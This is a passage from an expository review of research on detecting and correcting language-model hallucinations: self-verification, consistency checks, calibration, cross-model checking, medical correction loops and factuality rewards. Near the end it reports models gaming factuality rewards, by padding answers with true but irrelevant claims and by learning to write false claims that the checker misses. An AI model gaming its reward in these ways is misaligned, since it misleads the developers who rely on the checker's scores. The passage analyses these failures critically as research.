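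The internal signal may also be weaker for these errors, because the model can recall each of the facts involved. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on paired questions about scientists, which the model could get wrong even when it correctly answered a separate question about each relevant fact. Where it had answered the separate questions correctly, six detectors based on internal activity or uncertainty had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.73. The comparison didn't include Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe, which might do better. A version of MiniCheck that received full profiles of the scientists reached 0.93.

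## Whether a model can check its own output

In the test on scientists, Llama-3.1-8B got paired questions wrong even when it could state each relevant fact separately. Asking for the facts one at a time might let such a model correct itself. When a model checks its own text, researchers call it self-verification. The simplest form needs no documents, second model or access to the model's internal activity, so anyone who can prompt a chatbot can try it.

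### Why it might fail and why it might work

The argument against self-verification is that whatever caused an error can also keep the model from detecting it. If a generator invents a birthday because its training text lacked the real one, it has no correct date to check against. If it learned the toaster hoax as true, it will confirm the hoax when asked. The classifier in Kalai and colleagues' proof illustrates the problem because it accepts whatever text the generator is most likely to write, including errors.

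A model may be able to catch some of its own errors, because not all of them come from missing knowledge and judging an answer can be easier than producing one. To name politicians born in New York, a model has to find people by their birthplace, but to check one name it only has to recall where that person was born. A fresh question may therefore prompt the model to recall a fact that its first answer missed.

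Kalai and colleagues' inequality implies that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements as correct or incorrect, so a model may be able to catch some of its own errors. But the classifier in their inequality has to reject errors picked at random, which should be easier than rejecting errors the model wrote itself.

Both arguments can be right about different errors. Self-verification should catch mistakes in recalling facts the model knows, but miss errors about facts it never learned or learned wrongly. Its usefulness depends on how common each kind of error is.

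### Falsehoods written on request

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) started with 26,803 sentences that state known facts, for example that the musician Paul Mounsey comes from Scotland. A model paraphrased each sentence, then changed one keyword, such as Scotland to Ireland, to make a false but believable version. The same model later judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, answering yes or no either directly or after reasoning step by step.

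| Model | False sentences caught, direct | False sentences caught, with reasoning | Flags that were right, direct | Flags that were right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 84.8% | 89.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo missed nearly four in five of its own false sentences when it answered directly. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. Kadotani and colleagues think reasoning draws out knowledge stored in the model. For example, once the model has written that Mounsey is Scottish, it can compare this with the sentence it is checking.

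Because half of the test sentences were false, the precision figures understate how much reasoning would add to false alarms in a text with fewer errors. The published results imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged about 4% of the true sentences when it answered directly and 11% when it reasoned first. In a text of 1,000 sentences with 100 false ones, the model would flag 58 false sentences and about 101 true ones when reasoning first.

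GPT-3.5 Turbo also caught a larger share of false sentences when the facts were popular. Kadotani and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and divided the facts into 20 groups. The rank correlation between a group's popularity and the share of false sentences caught was 0.574. The model caught more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It therefore checks worst on the subjects it knows least about, which are also where generators make most of their errors.

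The 58.2% is probably too optimistic for natural hallucinations. A model that changes Scotland to Ireland on request starts from the right answer and may know it well. If a model knows 60% of the facts in a test, it could recognise about 60% of the requested falsehoods. But its unprompted errors come mostly from the other 40%, where it has no correct answer to compare them with.

Kadotani and colleagues argue that the requested falsehoods resemble natural ones, because both come from the same model. To test this, they blanked out the changed keyword and had the model fill the gap. It produced the same false word 3.17% of the time, which is low but about four times the 0.775% expected by chance. The result is hard to interpret either way, because the model presumably filled many gaps correctly, and a correct word can't match the false one. Counting only the gaps it filled wrongly would have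 been more informative.

### Consistency and truth

Instead of asking a model whether its text is true, a checker can ask it to write the text again and look for contradictions. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. For each passage, GPT-3 wrote 20 more versions from the same prompt, with some randomness. A language model then compared each original sentence with each new version and said whether the version supported it. If $x_i^n$ is 0 when version $n$ supports sentence $i$ and 1 when it doesn't, the suspicion score is

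$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

A sentence that 6 of the 20 versions support scores 0.7. The average passage has eight sentences, so checking it takes 20 extra passages and 160 comparisons.

SelfCheckGPT worked well for its time. Its average score for a passage correlated with the human ratings at 0.78, compared with at most 0.58 for GPT-3's own word probabilities. It scored 93 on the area under the precision-recall curve for finding inaccurate sentences, where guessing scores 73. It was less good at finding accurate sentences, scoring 67 against 27 for guessing.

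A consistency check can catch errors, but it can also miss false statements and flag true ones. It would have flagged all three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. But a model that learned the toaster hoax would name MacMasters in every version, so the false sentence would get a perfect score. A true detail can also look suspicious, because a version that leaves it out doesn't support it.

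Manakul and colleagues measured what outside evidence adds by replacing the 20 versions with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86, even though one paragraph can't cover everything in a longer passage.

When the documents are available, checking an answer for self-consistency is a poor substitute for checking it against them. In the RAGTruth comparison that Danilevsky and colleagues used for their hallucination detector, SelfCheckGPT caught 58% of the hallucinated answers, and only 35% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Their adapter, which uses the documents, did much better on both measures.

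### Asking fresh questions

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested the idea that a model knows more than its first answer shows. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

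In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The method then prompts the model for Clinton's birthplace. The model answers Chicago, and the final list omits her.

When Llama 65B, an open model, listed people born in a given place, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual birthplace questions correctly. The model could therefore correctly state many birthplaces that it failed to use when it wrote the lists. The two percentages measure different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much asking again improves accuracy.

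The full method raised the share of listed names that were correct from 17% to 36%. On average, wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Most of the improvement came from deleting errors, but the model also deleted some correct names.

Lists like these suit self-verification especially well because checking a name is much easier than finding one. Biographies are a better test of how the method works on ordinary text. Their FActScore rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Together, these figures imply that supported facts per biography fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, and unsupported facts from roughly 7.3 to 3.5. The method therefore removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones.

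Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this score beats the 61.6% scored by PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. But the comparison relies on an automatic scorer. Min and colleagues' human annotators had given PerplexityAI's biographies 72%, so the lead may be due to the scorer. Even on the automatic scores, PerplexityAI did better on the rarest facts, where a model's memory helps least.

A model that checks its draft by asking itself questions tends to repeat its errors if the draft is still in view. Answering each question in a separate prompt, without the draft, raised the biography score from 60.8% to 63.7%. Adding a step in which the model compares each new answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%, so the comparison seems to have helped more than hiding the draft.

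Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The set has only 55 questions, so the difference could be chance. But Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to answer yes when asked whether a claim was true, even if it was false. Asking "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is therefore safer than asking "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"

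A model gains no new knowledge by checking its own output. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that self-verification without outside data may confirm wrong answers, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering, where a model needs detailed and current information.

### The same check with and without tools

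*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared self-checking with and without tools. A model answered a question, criticised the answer's plausibility and truth, and then corrected the answer, for up to three rounds. In one version the model could search Google while writing the criticism, and in the other it used the same prompt but had to write the evidence from memory. The table shows F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, averaged over three sets of 500 questions.

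| Model | First answer | Checked from memory | Checked with search | With search, correcting only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-003 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| ChatGPT | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 | 74.5 |

Checking answers from memory made no difference for the older model and added 2.3 points for ChatGPT. Checking them with search added 5.6 points for the older model and 7.7 for ChatGPT. Since the prompt was the same, most of the benefit came from the search evidence rather than from having the model review its answer.

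In the last column, the experimenters told the system which answers were wrong, and it tried to correct only those. This added almost another five points for both models. Even with search, the models missed a good part of the possible gain because they couldn't tell which answers needed correcting.

Gou and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable judges of their own work, but their mathematics results are more favourable to self-checking. The models wrote short programs to solve problems, and the tool was a Python interpreter that ran them. Averaged over three sets of problems, ChatGPT gained 5.5 points from checking its programs without running them and 7.0 points when it had the results. Text-Davinci-003 gained 5.1 and 7.3. Most of the gain came from one set of problems about tables, and Text-Davinci-003 did worse on two of the sets after checking itself.

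The contrast between facts and mathematics still makes sense. A model can find a mistake in a calculation by working through it again, because the problem contains all the information it needs, but it can't work out a person's birthday that way.

### Judging the sentences of a long answer

Obeso and colleagues tested self-verification in their long-answer experiments. After a Llama model finished an answer, they quoted one of its sentences back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no. They used only sentences whose labelled details were either all supported or all hallucinated, which should make the task easier.

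The models' judgments had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did considerably better than the 8-billion-parameter one, so current models, which contain more knowledge, may do even better.

Obeso and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters to answer the same question, with up to 10,000 examples for long answers. The adapters improved the results only marginally, which is surprising because the team's LoRA probes, which read the model's internal activity, reached about 0.9 on the entities in long answers. The two tests score different units of text, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model's internal activity contains useful signals about its errors that its yes-or-no answers don't reflect.

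Obeso and colleagues' prompt may have held the models back. It asked for a yes or no, the model wrote no reasoning, and the full draft stayed in view. Kadotani and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps, and Dhuliawala and colleagues' suggest that open questions with the draft hidden work better. Obeso and colleagues chose their format because a sentence in a long answer often makes no sense without the ones before it, and because it did best among the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that training examples with written reasoning might have improved the adapters. Until someone tests that, the failure of a simple yes-or-no check on long answers doesn't show that every form of self-verification fails on them.

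### Training a model to question its answers

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFY, a method that trains a model to check its own output and write a hidden record of the check before it replies.

Suppose someone asks where Hillary Clinton was born, and the model first thinks of New York. A training record could then go as follows:

1. The model gives its first answer, New York.
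2. A verification question approaches the fact from another side, such as "Which US state was Hillary Clinton born in?"
3. The model answers that question without seeing its first answer, and says Illinois.
4. With the new question and answer in view, it answers the original question again and says Chicago.
5. A judge compares Chicago with New York and calls them inconsistent.
6. The model tells the user that it doesn't know.

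The model withholds its answer here even though its second attempt was right. It learns to treat disagreement as a reason not to answer.

During training, the model being trained writes all the answers, while a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes the verification questions and judges consistency. After training, the smaller model does all three tasks itself.

Ordinary fine-tuning on such records would teach the model to reproduce everything in them, including "New York". Altinisik and colleagues therefore leave false answers out of the loss, a step they call masking. If $x$ is the user's question, $s_j$ is stage $j$ of the record, and $H_j$ is 1 when that stage contains a false answer, training minimises

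$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\ \sum_{t\in s_j}\log P(t \mid x, s_{<j}, t_{<})$$

where $t$ is a token in the stage and $t_<$ the tokens before it. The model still reads the false answer as part of $s_{<j}$, so it learns how to respond to an error without learning to write it. HaluAgent treats search results in the same way.

Altinisik and colleagues trained on some TriviaQA questions and tested on others. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B per 100 questions.

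| Version | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Trained to refuse questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| Untrained, refusing when repeated answers disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| VeriFY, without masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 22.9 |
| VeriFY, with false answers masked | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |

With masking, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 9.7%, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. On 4.8 of every 100 questions, the model declined to answer although the original had been right. Since right answers fell by only 2.7 per 100, it must also have correctly answered some questions that the original got wrong or skipped.

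VeriFY offers a much better tradeoff than training the model simply to refuse, which removed a few more wrong answers but also lost 12.7 points of right ones. For this model, VeriFY improves only slightly on plain self-consistency, with 1.6 points fewer wrong answers and 0.3 points more right ones. Its main advantage over self-consistency here is that the model doesn't need to generate several full answers when it is used. The improvement is much larger for some smaller models. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 14.8% of questions correctly with self-consistency, because it often failed to compare its own repeated answers, and 50.0% after VeriFY.

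The evidence for masking itself is weaker. Masking raised Gemma's right answers by 3.8 points and its wrong answers by 3.1 points, so it mainly made the model answer more often. The summary score that Altinisik and colleagues use to balance the two rose from 90.6 to 91.1 with masking.

VeriFY also can't do much about consistent errors. Altinisik and colleagues kept only the records in which a right first answer was consistent with the second, or a wrong one was inconsistent. This excluded cases in which the model gave a wrong answer and then confirmed it. Including them would have taught the model conflicting lessons about what consistency means, but without them the training data has no examples of confident falsehoods that the model should withhold.

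After learning to check itself, Gemma was still wrong on more than a third of the questions it answered in each of three other question sets. The share of its answers that were right rose from 44% to 56% on HotpotQA, from 54% to 64% on NQ-Open, and from 50% to 58% on the November 2025 release of FreshQA.

### Calibrated certainty

A generator can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Danilevsky and colleagues' library of Granite adapters includes a LoRA adapter for this. After the model has answered, a short prompt makes it return one of ten certainty levels, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. It can also return a level before it answers, so a developer could send questions with low certainty to a larger model.

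The adapter aims at calibration, which means that about 85% of the answers given 85% certainty should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a model falls short. It groups answers by their stated certainty and averages the gaps between certainty and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{certainty}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 85% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 35% confidence and gets 40 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.10.

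On MMLU, which the developers left out of training, the adapter's average error across subjects was 0.064, compared with 0.20 for the base model. The highest error on any subject was 0.10 for the adapter and 0.60 for the base model. The adapter's average error is smaller than the 0.10 step between certainty levels.

Scores can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 65% of the time could give every answer a certainty of 65%. Its calibration error would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5, and the scores wouldn't help a reader choose which answers to check. Danilevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may seem to cluster in the middle, and they don't report an AUC. They also caution that the calibration holds for sets of answers, so an individual score can be surprising.

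The adapter's score covers a whole answer rather than each claim in it, and is most useful for deciding when to run a search. FIRE and EAVer both use a model's confidence to decide this, but FIRE's confidence changed with the format of the answer. A trained score might be more consistent, though nobody seems to have tried this adapter in either system.

### Whether a different model is a better checker

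It seems natural to give the job to another model. Whether that helps depends on what the checker uses to reach its verdict.

If a check relies on the generator's own uncertainty, another model is usually a poor replacement for the generator. Manakul and colleagues tried to estimate GPT-3's uncertainty from the probabilities that LLaMA, a different model, gave to the same text. The best of these measures had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities, and one measure had a negative correlation. For a similar reason, Danilevsky and colleagues say that their certainty adapter isn't meant for answers from other models.

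The VeriFY experiments support the same conclusion. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on records from a Qwen model, it declined only 1.5% of questions, compared with 16% after training on its own records. They suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently. Records from a larger model in the same family can have the same effect. Gemma-2-2B declined 28% of questions after training on its own records but about 4% after training on Gemma-2-9B's. The larger model knows more, so its records probably taught the smaller one to answer questions it should have declined.

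If a checker only has to compare texts, the model that reads better should check better, regardless of which model wrote them. When ChatGPT replaced GPT-3 in comparing GPT-3's passages with four other versions GPT-3 had written, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.73 to 0.76. ChatGPT added no independent knowledge, because it judged each sentence against GPT-3's own versions.

A checker that can't search needs information that the generator lacks. Obeso and colleagues suggest that text from larger models was harder for their probes to check because smaller models lack the information needed to verify it. A small checker may therefore be least useful for the strongest generators unless it can search.

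A larger model may not know more about the fact either, because models learn from much the same public text. Several models may fail to learn a fact that appears only once on the web, or may learn a hoax that stays on Wikipedia for nine years. Models can also share mistakes in reasoning. In Eldifrawi and colleagues' example about masks, three models drew the same wrong conclusion from a newer article. In one of FacTool's programming problems, every newly written solution mishandled the number zero. These are single cases, and none of the experiments described here measures how often two models make the same error. VeriFY's records failed to transfer between model families, which hints that models don't all doubt the same answers. That would help cross-checking.

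Cross-examination appears unreliable, at least with older models. In LM vs LM, a 2023 method, one model questions another and looks for contradictions in its replies. On RAGTruth, it caught 77% of the hallucinated answers, but only 19% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

A checker may also favour text for reasons unrelated to truth. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes how six recent models attempted tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. The models were judging whole pieces of work, so the finding may not apply to checking a single fact, such as a date. It also compares models with people, so it doesn't show whether a second model would be a less biased checker. The second model would have the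 same bias if models like one another's style as much as their own.

Developers can easily underestimate the effect of shared errors. Suppose a text contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a developer's checker missed 30% of the planted errors in a test. If it performs as well on this text, it misses 6 of the 20 false claims. If it flags no true claims and the developer deletes everything it flags, 93% of the remaining claims are true.

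Suppose the checker shares the generator's error on 11 of the 20 false claims. It accepts all 11 and misses 30% of the other 9, so about 14 false claims (70%) stay in the text. The text is then 85% true, only five points better than before the check. The test on planted errors didn't reveal this problem because the person who planted them didn't choose errors that both models make.

A second check might not help either. A checker that misses 30% of errors independently of the first would reduce 6 missed errors to about 2. But a checker that had learned the same 11 false claims would accept all 11, however many times it ran. To catch them, it would need evidence that contradicts what it learned, and its verdict would have to follow that evidence.

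## Correcting, withholding and training on the verdicts

Once a checker has flagged a claim, a system can correct it, delete it, withhold the whole answer or show the reader the evidence. A developer can also use the verdicts to train the generator. The checker's mistakes have different effects in each case. When it wrongly flags a true claim, the reader loses one fact if the system deletes the claim, but may get an error that the generator never made if the system "corrects" it.

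### Searching again or rewriting

RARR is an early correction method from the 2023 paper *Researching and Revising What Language Models Say, Using Language Models*. It searches for evidence about the claims in a finished text and edits the parts that contradict the evidence, while trying to leave the rest unchanged. CRITIC, from the same year, also revises answers after a search.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, point out that such methods assume the search results are relevant. Most of them also give the user an answer whether or not it holds up. Their own system, KALMV, works with a generator that answers from retrieved passages. A small language model reads the question, the passage and the answer, and chooses one of three verdicts:

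- The passage doesn't help to answer the question.
- The passage helps, but the answer isn't based on it.
- Neither problem applies.

Suppose a user asks how dense Saturn is. If the retrieved passage describes Saturn's rings, KALMV searches again and excludes passages it has already tried. If the passage gives the right density but the answer gives Jupiter's, KALMV keeps the passage and has the generator answer again, with some randomness so that the answer can change. It repeats either step up to a limit, such as ten attempts. If the verifier never accepts an answer, KALMV can withhold its response.

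Baek and colleagues labelled the verifier's training data automatically. If the passage didn't contain the known answer, they labelled the example a retrieval error. If the passage contained the known answer but shared no words with the generated one, they labelled the example a failure to use the evidence. The second rule is crude because a wrong answer can also appear in the passage. If the question is which of two planets is denser, for example, the passage probably names both, so the rule would miss the error.

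In 2023 Baek and colleagues reported that KALMV recognised both kinds of error and made answers more accurate on questions about Wikipedia and Wikidata. The generators of that time are now obsolete, but distinguishing the two errors is still useful, because rewriting an answer can't help if the passage is about something else.

### Medical answers checked fact by fact

Two 2026 studies of medical answers, described below, build on *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system uses GPT-4o for every step. It writes an answer from cancer guidelines, splits the answer into facts (seven on average), and retrieves new guideline passages to judge each fact true or false. It rewrites the false ones and checks them again, up to three times, then puts the corrected facts into a new answer.

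Vladika and colleagues tuned the prompts on a validation set about prostate cancer. They then tested the system on 60 questions about prostate and breast cancer, and on 80 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan treatment.

| | Validation | Test questions | Tumour board |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts caught | 78% | 47% | 44% |
| Flags that were right | 66% | 100% | 97% |
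| Answers improved | 20% | 12% | 40% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 2% | 6% |

On all three sets, checking improved more answers than it damaged, but it missed more than half of the false facts outside the validation set. The paper's summary of "up to 40%" improved answers and 80% of hallucinations detected combines the best results of two different set-ups. The 80% comes from MedGemma, a medical model, on the validation set, while GPT-4o caught 38% of hallucinations in the test questions and 25% in the tumour board cases. The 40% comes from ratings by one medically trained scientist working under supervision. When four physicians rated answers to the test questions blind, the improvement was 12%.

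The choice of correction model also matters. On the validation set, MedGemma improved 30% of answers and worsened 6%, but OpenBioLLM, another medical model, improved 4% and worsened 10%. A correction step with an unsuitable model could therefore make answers worse.

### When correction creates the error

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tracked the damage claim by claim. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European heart guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. Three runs with each of four search set-ups produced 1,920 final answers.

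The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker refuted in the first round, and a clinician confirmed the ones they classed as hallucinations. Only 284 of the claims (47%) were hallucinations. The checker was wrong about 235, and the other 87 agreed with a different source or a different version of the guidelines.

Many of the 606 were repeats of the same claim. The table shows what happened to the distinct claims.

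| Outcome | Wrong claims | Right claims, refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

Correction fixed 38 wrong claims and turned 15 right ones into errors. When the checker wrongly flags a correct claim, the rewriter can get it past the checker only by changing what it says. The loop ended with no refuted claims left 85–95% of the time, but that shows only that the checker had stopped flagging anything.

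Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, and conclude that the system reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. This is much too generous, because the 1.7% includes only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. When the clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, the results implied that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. On that estimate, the checker had caught 284 of roughly 740 wrong claims, or 39%, and the system can't correct errors that the checker misses. The sample is small, so the true share caught could plausibly be from 23% to 75%, but even 75% is too low for a tenfold reduction.

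One safeguard is to have a second model check each refuted claim before it is rewritten. Given the same claims and evidence, GPT-5.4 agreed with the checker on 82% of the genuine hallucinations and 48% of the claims the checker had wrongly refuted. Rewriting only when both models agreed would have avoided about half of the mistaken rewrites but left 18% of the caught hallucinations in place. Deleting refuted claims instead of rewriting them would avoid new errors, but in this study it would have removed more right claims than wrong ones.

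### Showing readers the evidence

A system can also leave the text alone and let the reader decide. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, built a tool that colours each sentence red, orange or green. Readers can open a sentence to see its claims, the web passages for each claim, a verdict on each passage and the model's reasons. They can also exclude a passage or a whole type of source, such as blogs, and the score updates. The score is

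$$\text{credibility} = \frac{\text{pieces of evidence that support the claims}}{\text{all pieces of evidence}}$$

If two of three passages support a claim, it scores 0.67 and is coloured green. Every passage counts equally, so the books that repeated the toaster hoax would have outweighed a single correction. A reader who opened the passages might notice that they all copied one another, but the colour alone would be misleading. Search is the tool's main weakness too. Of 30 wrong verdicts that Boonsanong and colleagues examined, 16 came from bad retrieval, 8 from badly split claims and 6 from faulty judgement.

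Controlled experiments suggest that evidence helps readers more than explanations do. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as an article's main finding. About 30% of the answers were plausible falsehoods planted by the experimenters. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages and the 30% share of wrong answers.

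| What people saw | Time per answer | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People who saw explanations accepted most of the wrong answers and were just as confident as the other groups.

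The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. Participants had been told that a second AI would check the answer, and a good checker would argue against a wrong one. But when a checker wrongly returns "supported", its rationale is likely to be this kind of confident justification.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 308 people that had a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources had a weaker effect on reliance on right answers, but still increased it, and they made people rely less on wrong answers. People who saw contradictions within an explanation also accepted fewer wrong answers.

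Readers look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) let people open two passages before they accepted or rejected a model's verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of them opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. They opened the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed. They knew they were in an experiment about checking claims, so they may have been more diligent than ordinary chatbot users.

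More trust isn't necessarily a good result. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians saw AI treatment recommendations. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% when the recommendations came as separate claims linked to guidelines. This doesn't show whether the clinicians became better at rejecting bad recommendations. In the test by Irons and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers.

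Participants in a small test of *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that links claims in a model's answers about research papers to evidence, trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface. Their reliance on the model's text didn't change significantly, possibly because they were short of time.

Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, 2025) compared standard warnings about hallucination with warnings tailored to the output. When the output contained many hallucinations, people given tailored warnings answered 81% of questions correctly, against 69% for those given standard ones. A checker that flags the doubtful claim should therefore help more than a notice that AI can make mistakes, provided it flags the right claim.

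### Turning verdicts into a reward

Before releasing a generator, a developer can also train it with reinforcement learning, using a checker's verdicts on its answers as the reward. Veri-R1 and OpenFC use reinforcement learning to train the checkers themselves.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied this to long answers. They used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each with Google. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and reduced this to under five seconds. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the checker supports $F$ of them, the reward is

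$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,Q$$

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail. $Q$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original generator, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The developer chooses the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

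The detail term offsets a generator's ability to raise its precision by saying less. Suppose one answer has 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another has 50, 40 of them supported. The first term gives the short answer 9/11, or 0.82, and the long one 40/51, or 0.78, although the long answer contains 31 more supported facts. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the short answer still scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.82. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the long one scores higher, at 1.16 to 1.05, and its ten unsupported claims hardly count against it.

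The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six sets of questions. The model in the second row was trained only to imitate its own most precise answers, and the later rows add reinforcement learning. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
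| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Imitation shows the simplest trick. Precision rose by 11 points, but the model gave a quarter fewer supported facts.

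Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best factuality scores but the worst answers. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, and a checker that judges claims one at a time does not penalize these. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

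The relevance term largely fixed this. With only the precision and relevance terms, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, supported claims rose, and GPT-4o slightly preferred the new answers. Putting more weight on detail brought the padding back, which suggests that developers have to tune the weights, not just include all three terms.

### Rewards for caution

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares VeriScore rewards with a binary reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. Under the binary reward, many true claims can't make up for one error, but the model could learn to give short answers because every extra claim is another chance to make an error. Training also keeps the model close to a reference model, which should limit such changes.

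*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward for the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. A language model scores each sentence of the reasoning against the evidence, and the average is added to the reward for a correct answer. This average may have the same weakness as precision, since easy, well-supported sentences would raise it.

A reward can also teach a generator to withhold answers, which VeriFY teaches by imitation. For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. This improves only slightly on the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and get 0.1 by declining, so the reward still favours guessing. Declining scores higher only when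 the chance of being right is below 10%. If the developer wants answers only when the model is more likely right than wrong, declining has to earn 0.5 points.

### Exploiting the checker's errors

Relevance and detail terms can't stop a generator from learning what the checker gets wrong. Suppose a generator writes 100 claims, 40 of them false, and the checker catches 30 of the false ones. If training eliminates every kind of claim that the checker catches, 70 claims remain. Precision is then 100% according to the checker, but 10 of the 70 claims are false, so the true figure is 86%. Further training may increase the share of false claims, because a false claim that the checker accepts gets the same reward as a true one and may be easier to write.

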